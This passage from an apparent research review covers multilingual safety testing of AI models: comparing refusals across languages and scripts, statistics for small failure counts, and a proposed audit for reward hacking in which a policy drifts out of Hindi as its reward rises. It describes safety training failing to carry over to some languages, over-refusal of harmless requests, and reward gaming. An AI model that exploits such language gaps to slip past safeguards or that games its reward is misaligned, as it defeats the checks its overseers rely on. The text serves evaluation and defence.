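Testers should change the harmless counterparts in the same way as the harmful requests. If a model refuses both more often in Latin letters, it is more cautious about that script. If its refusals drop only for the harmful requests, its safety training has failed to carry over to that script.

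Mixed-language requests should also be tested alongside intermediate versions. A Hinglish request, for example, would be compared with the same request in English, in Hindi in its usual script, and in Hindi in Latin letters. If failures rise when the script changes but don't rise further when English words are added, the script is the more likely cause.

When researchers need a fixed amount of mixing, Gupta and colleagues recommend rules such as replacing every noun, but they note that the results are stylistically rigid. Rule-built text is useful for testing whether more mixing causes more failures, while natural text is better for testing what bilingual users will experience. Even an accurate translation can be unnatural. Canada's institute translated its prompts into formal Farsi, but people may write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which differs substantially.

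Native-speaker checks can also show how much of a performance gap between languages comes from translation. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on ordinary tasks in ten languages other than English, using machine translations that experts partly checked. They attribute 55% of the performance gap to the models. Translation faults affected at least 6.4% of the combinations of task and language. Because this second figure is not a share of the gap, it cannot be subtracted from the first to find the rest of the gap.

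Separate counts matter because very different models can have the same attack success rate. The figures below are invented, and each is a percentage of the responses in one language.

| Request and response | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: harmful help | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful: refusal or safe alternative | 97 | 97 | 48 |
| Harmful: misunderstanding | 1 | 1 | 50 |
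| Harmless: helpful answer | 95 | 55 | 48 |
| Harmless: refusal | 4 | 44 | 2 |
| Harmless: misunderstanding | 1 | 1 | 50 |

The attack success rate is 2% in all three languages. In Language A, the model also refuses almost half of the harmless requests. In Language B, it misunderstands half of all requests. It helped with 2 of the 50 harmful Language B requests it understood, or 4%. Its attack success rate could therefore rise as it gets better at understanding the language.

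In the joint exercise, a model passed one test because it made a mistake. A French prompt told the model never to discuss space travel, then asked it to decode a message about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded the message as a question about the world's largest country, so it didn't discuss space travel.

Testers need to label the language of each reply separately from its harmfulness, because a harmful answer in the wrong language is still harmful. One model in the joint exercise answered 50% of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score mostly describes answers in those two languages. In the agent exercise, one model almost always replied in the language of the task, while the other did so only about half the time on Telugu tasks.

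The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, recommends validating AI judges separately in each language and reporting results by language, script and type of harm. It also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product. If the model complies with a request in Zulu but the product blocks it, the protection comes from the guard model. The brief gives no results showing how well these practices work.

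### Translated prompts and prompts written for a culture

Translating the same request makes it possible to measure the effect of language, but whether a request is harmful can depend on where the user lives. One prompt in the joint exercise was meant to test misuse of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, so for them the prompt no longer tested a copyright violation.

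Translation can also leave out harms that have no English equivalent. Yong, Ermis and colleagues give the example of "banana", which some people in South-East Asia use as an insult for someone of Asian descent who has adopted Western values. The 2026 review cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A test set translated from English is unlikely to include either case.

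Prompts written by local people can cover such harms, but they don't measure the gap between languages. If a model fails on 10% of Hausa prompts and 2% of English prompts, it may be less safe in Hausa, or the Hausa prompts may be harder to handle safely.

One solution is to use both literal translations and localized versions of the same English questions, which Oppong and colleagues pair in LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. Comparing the English question with its literal translation measures the effect of language. Comparing the literal and localized versions measures the effect of local detail, provided that native speakers consider them equally harmful. Translating the localized version back into English would add a fourth condition, which would show whether the model has trouble with the local detail itself or only when that detail appears in a language such as Hausa.

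### What a few failures can show

Six failures in 300 requests is a rate of 2%, but another 300 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One common version is the Wilson interval:

**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.02 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be half or twice the measured one.

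Even if a test of 300 requests finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing no failures. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

When a test has few questions, a difference of one response can look like a trend. In the joint exercise, Japan's institute tested one model on about 50 sensitive questions and reported that 91.7% of its responses were acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one response. The institute suggested that the model was slightly safer in Japanese, but noted that the test needed more questions.

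Using the same requests in every language makes a small test more informative. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog, and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. The intervals for the rate of unsafe answers in English (0% to 4.9%) and Tagalog (2.9% to 14.7%) overlap. But because the requests were the same, we can look only at those whose outcome changed, and all five were worse in Tagalog. If language made no difference, the chance of all five changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For the eight in Swahili, it would be 0.8%. The evidence for a gap is therefore much stronger in Swahili, although the study used machine translation and a small guard model as its only grader.

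Repeated samples reduce uncertainty about how a model responds to the requests in the test, but not about how it would respond to other requests. A model that complies with a request 10% of the time has a 65% chance of complying at least once in ten attempts, so repetition reveals unstable refusals. Suppose, however, that the same six of 300 requests always fail and the other 294 never do. With ten samples each, the test has 60 failures in 3,000 responses, and the formula gives an interval of 1.6% to 2.6%. That interval is too narrow, because the test still covers only 300 requests.

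Researchers should also decide how to calculate the gap before they see the results, because choosing the method afterwards could change which model looks safest. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages and counted failures only where the English response was safe. On average, the models failed on 21.9% to 44.4% of these requests. When Migone calculated this rate in three ways from the same responses, nine of the ten models changed rank.

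### Why the worst of 72 results needs a second test

*Minionese* tested 18 languages in four forms, which gives 72 results for each model. With that many results, one or more can look bad by chance.

Suppose the true failure rate is 2% in every case and each result comes from 300 requests. The chance that any one result has 12 or more failures is about 1.9%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 72 does is:

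**1 − (1 − 0.019)⁷² ≈ 0.75**

So in three out of four such tests, the worst result would be 4% or higher, at least twice the true rate. The 95% interval for 12 failures runs from 2.3% to 6.9%, which excludes the true rate. The interval is valid for a result the researcher chose in advance, but not for the highest of 72.

Tests should consider the worst result as well as the average, because averages can hide serious failures. Yong, Ermis and colleagues illustrate this with harmlessness scores for older models in ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its weakest language (62.6 against 70.1).

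Researchers should retest the worst combination with 300 new requests. If the first result was bad luck, about six should fail. If 12 or more fail, luck is an unlikely explanation, because this time the combination was chosen before the test. Reusing the old requests wouldn't work as well, since a mistranslated prompt could fail again for the same reason.

An alternative is a stricter threshold, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so 72 comparisons give a level of 0.07%. A combination would then need at least 16 failures in 300 to count as having a failure rate above 2%. This would prevent most false alarms, but it would usually miss a language with a true failure rate of 4%, which would have about 12 failures.

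Fresh requests are also less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that many multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so a model that saw the English version in training may do unusually well on the translation. It recommends keeping some test sets private and replacing them regularly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ran the joint exercises, advises evaluators to adjust their methods on one set of items and report results from another. It also recommends repeated trials and uncertainty intervals. The guide covers ability tests and not refusal tests, but the statistical reasons for its advice apply equally to both.

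### Auditing a training run

To find out whether training rewarded the wrong thing, a developer would have to audit the reward before training and then monitor the run, because a test of the finished model can't show this. The proposed procedure below combines checks from separate studies.

1. **Check the reward before using it.** Native speakers rate good and bad answers in each language, and the developer compares the ratings with the reward scores. Using only bad answers would not distinguish a bonus for the language from poor judgement in it. The test should also include answers in different languages to the same prompt, because GRPO compares answers within a group. For an answer checker, the developer should use correct answers that the policy itself wrote, since their formatting may differ by language.
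2. **Track the output language during training.** The developer records the language of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, along with the average reward for each language. The language detector should check individual lines and words, and should be different from any detector in the reward. Otherwise, training could teach the policy to fool both.
3. **Grade samples independently.** At regular intervals, people or an AI judge with no part in the reward grade a random sample in each language, without seeing the reward scores. Native speakers check the judge in every language. A second sample, taken from the highest-scoring outputs, helps to find exploits but shouldn't be used to estimate how common they are.
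4. **Repeat the refusal test.** The developer runs the same harmful and harmless requests before and after training, then confirms any worrying change with fresh ones.

Comparing the second and third checks is especially informative. These invented figures describe a policy that is supposed to answer Hindi prompts in Hindi.

| Training step | Answers in Hindi (%) | Average reward | Independent rating (1 to 5) |
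|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 95 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 400 | 70 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 600 | 25 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Up to step 200, the reward and the independent rating rise together, so the policy is probably improving. After that, the reward keeps rising while the rating falls and the policy stops answering in Hindi, which suggests reward hacking. If the reward and the rating had both fallen, unstable training would be a better explanation. To confirm that the reward caused the switch, the developer could correct how the reward treats language, repeat the run with everything else the same, and see whether the policy keeps answering in Hindi.

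Researchers have tried parts of this procedure. The studies of mathematical reasoning tracked language during training. In the translation experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how often the trained models used the wrong language, and native speakers compared the final model's translations with the original model's. None of these studies applied the full set of checks to a run with a safety reward, so it is unknown how reliably such an audit would catch a harmful language bias.
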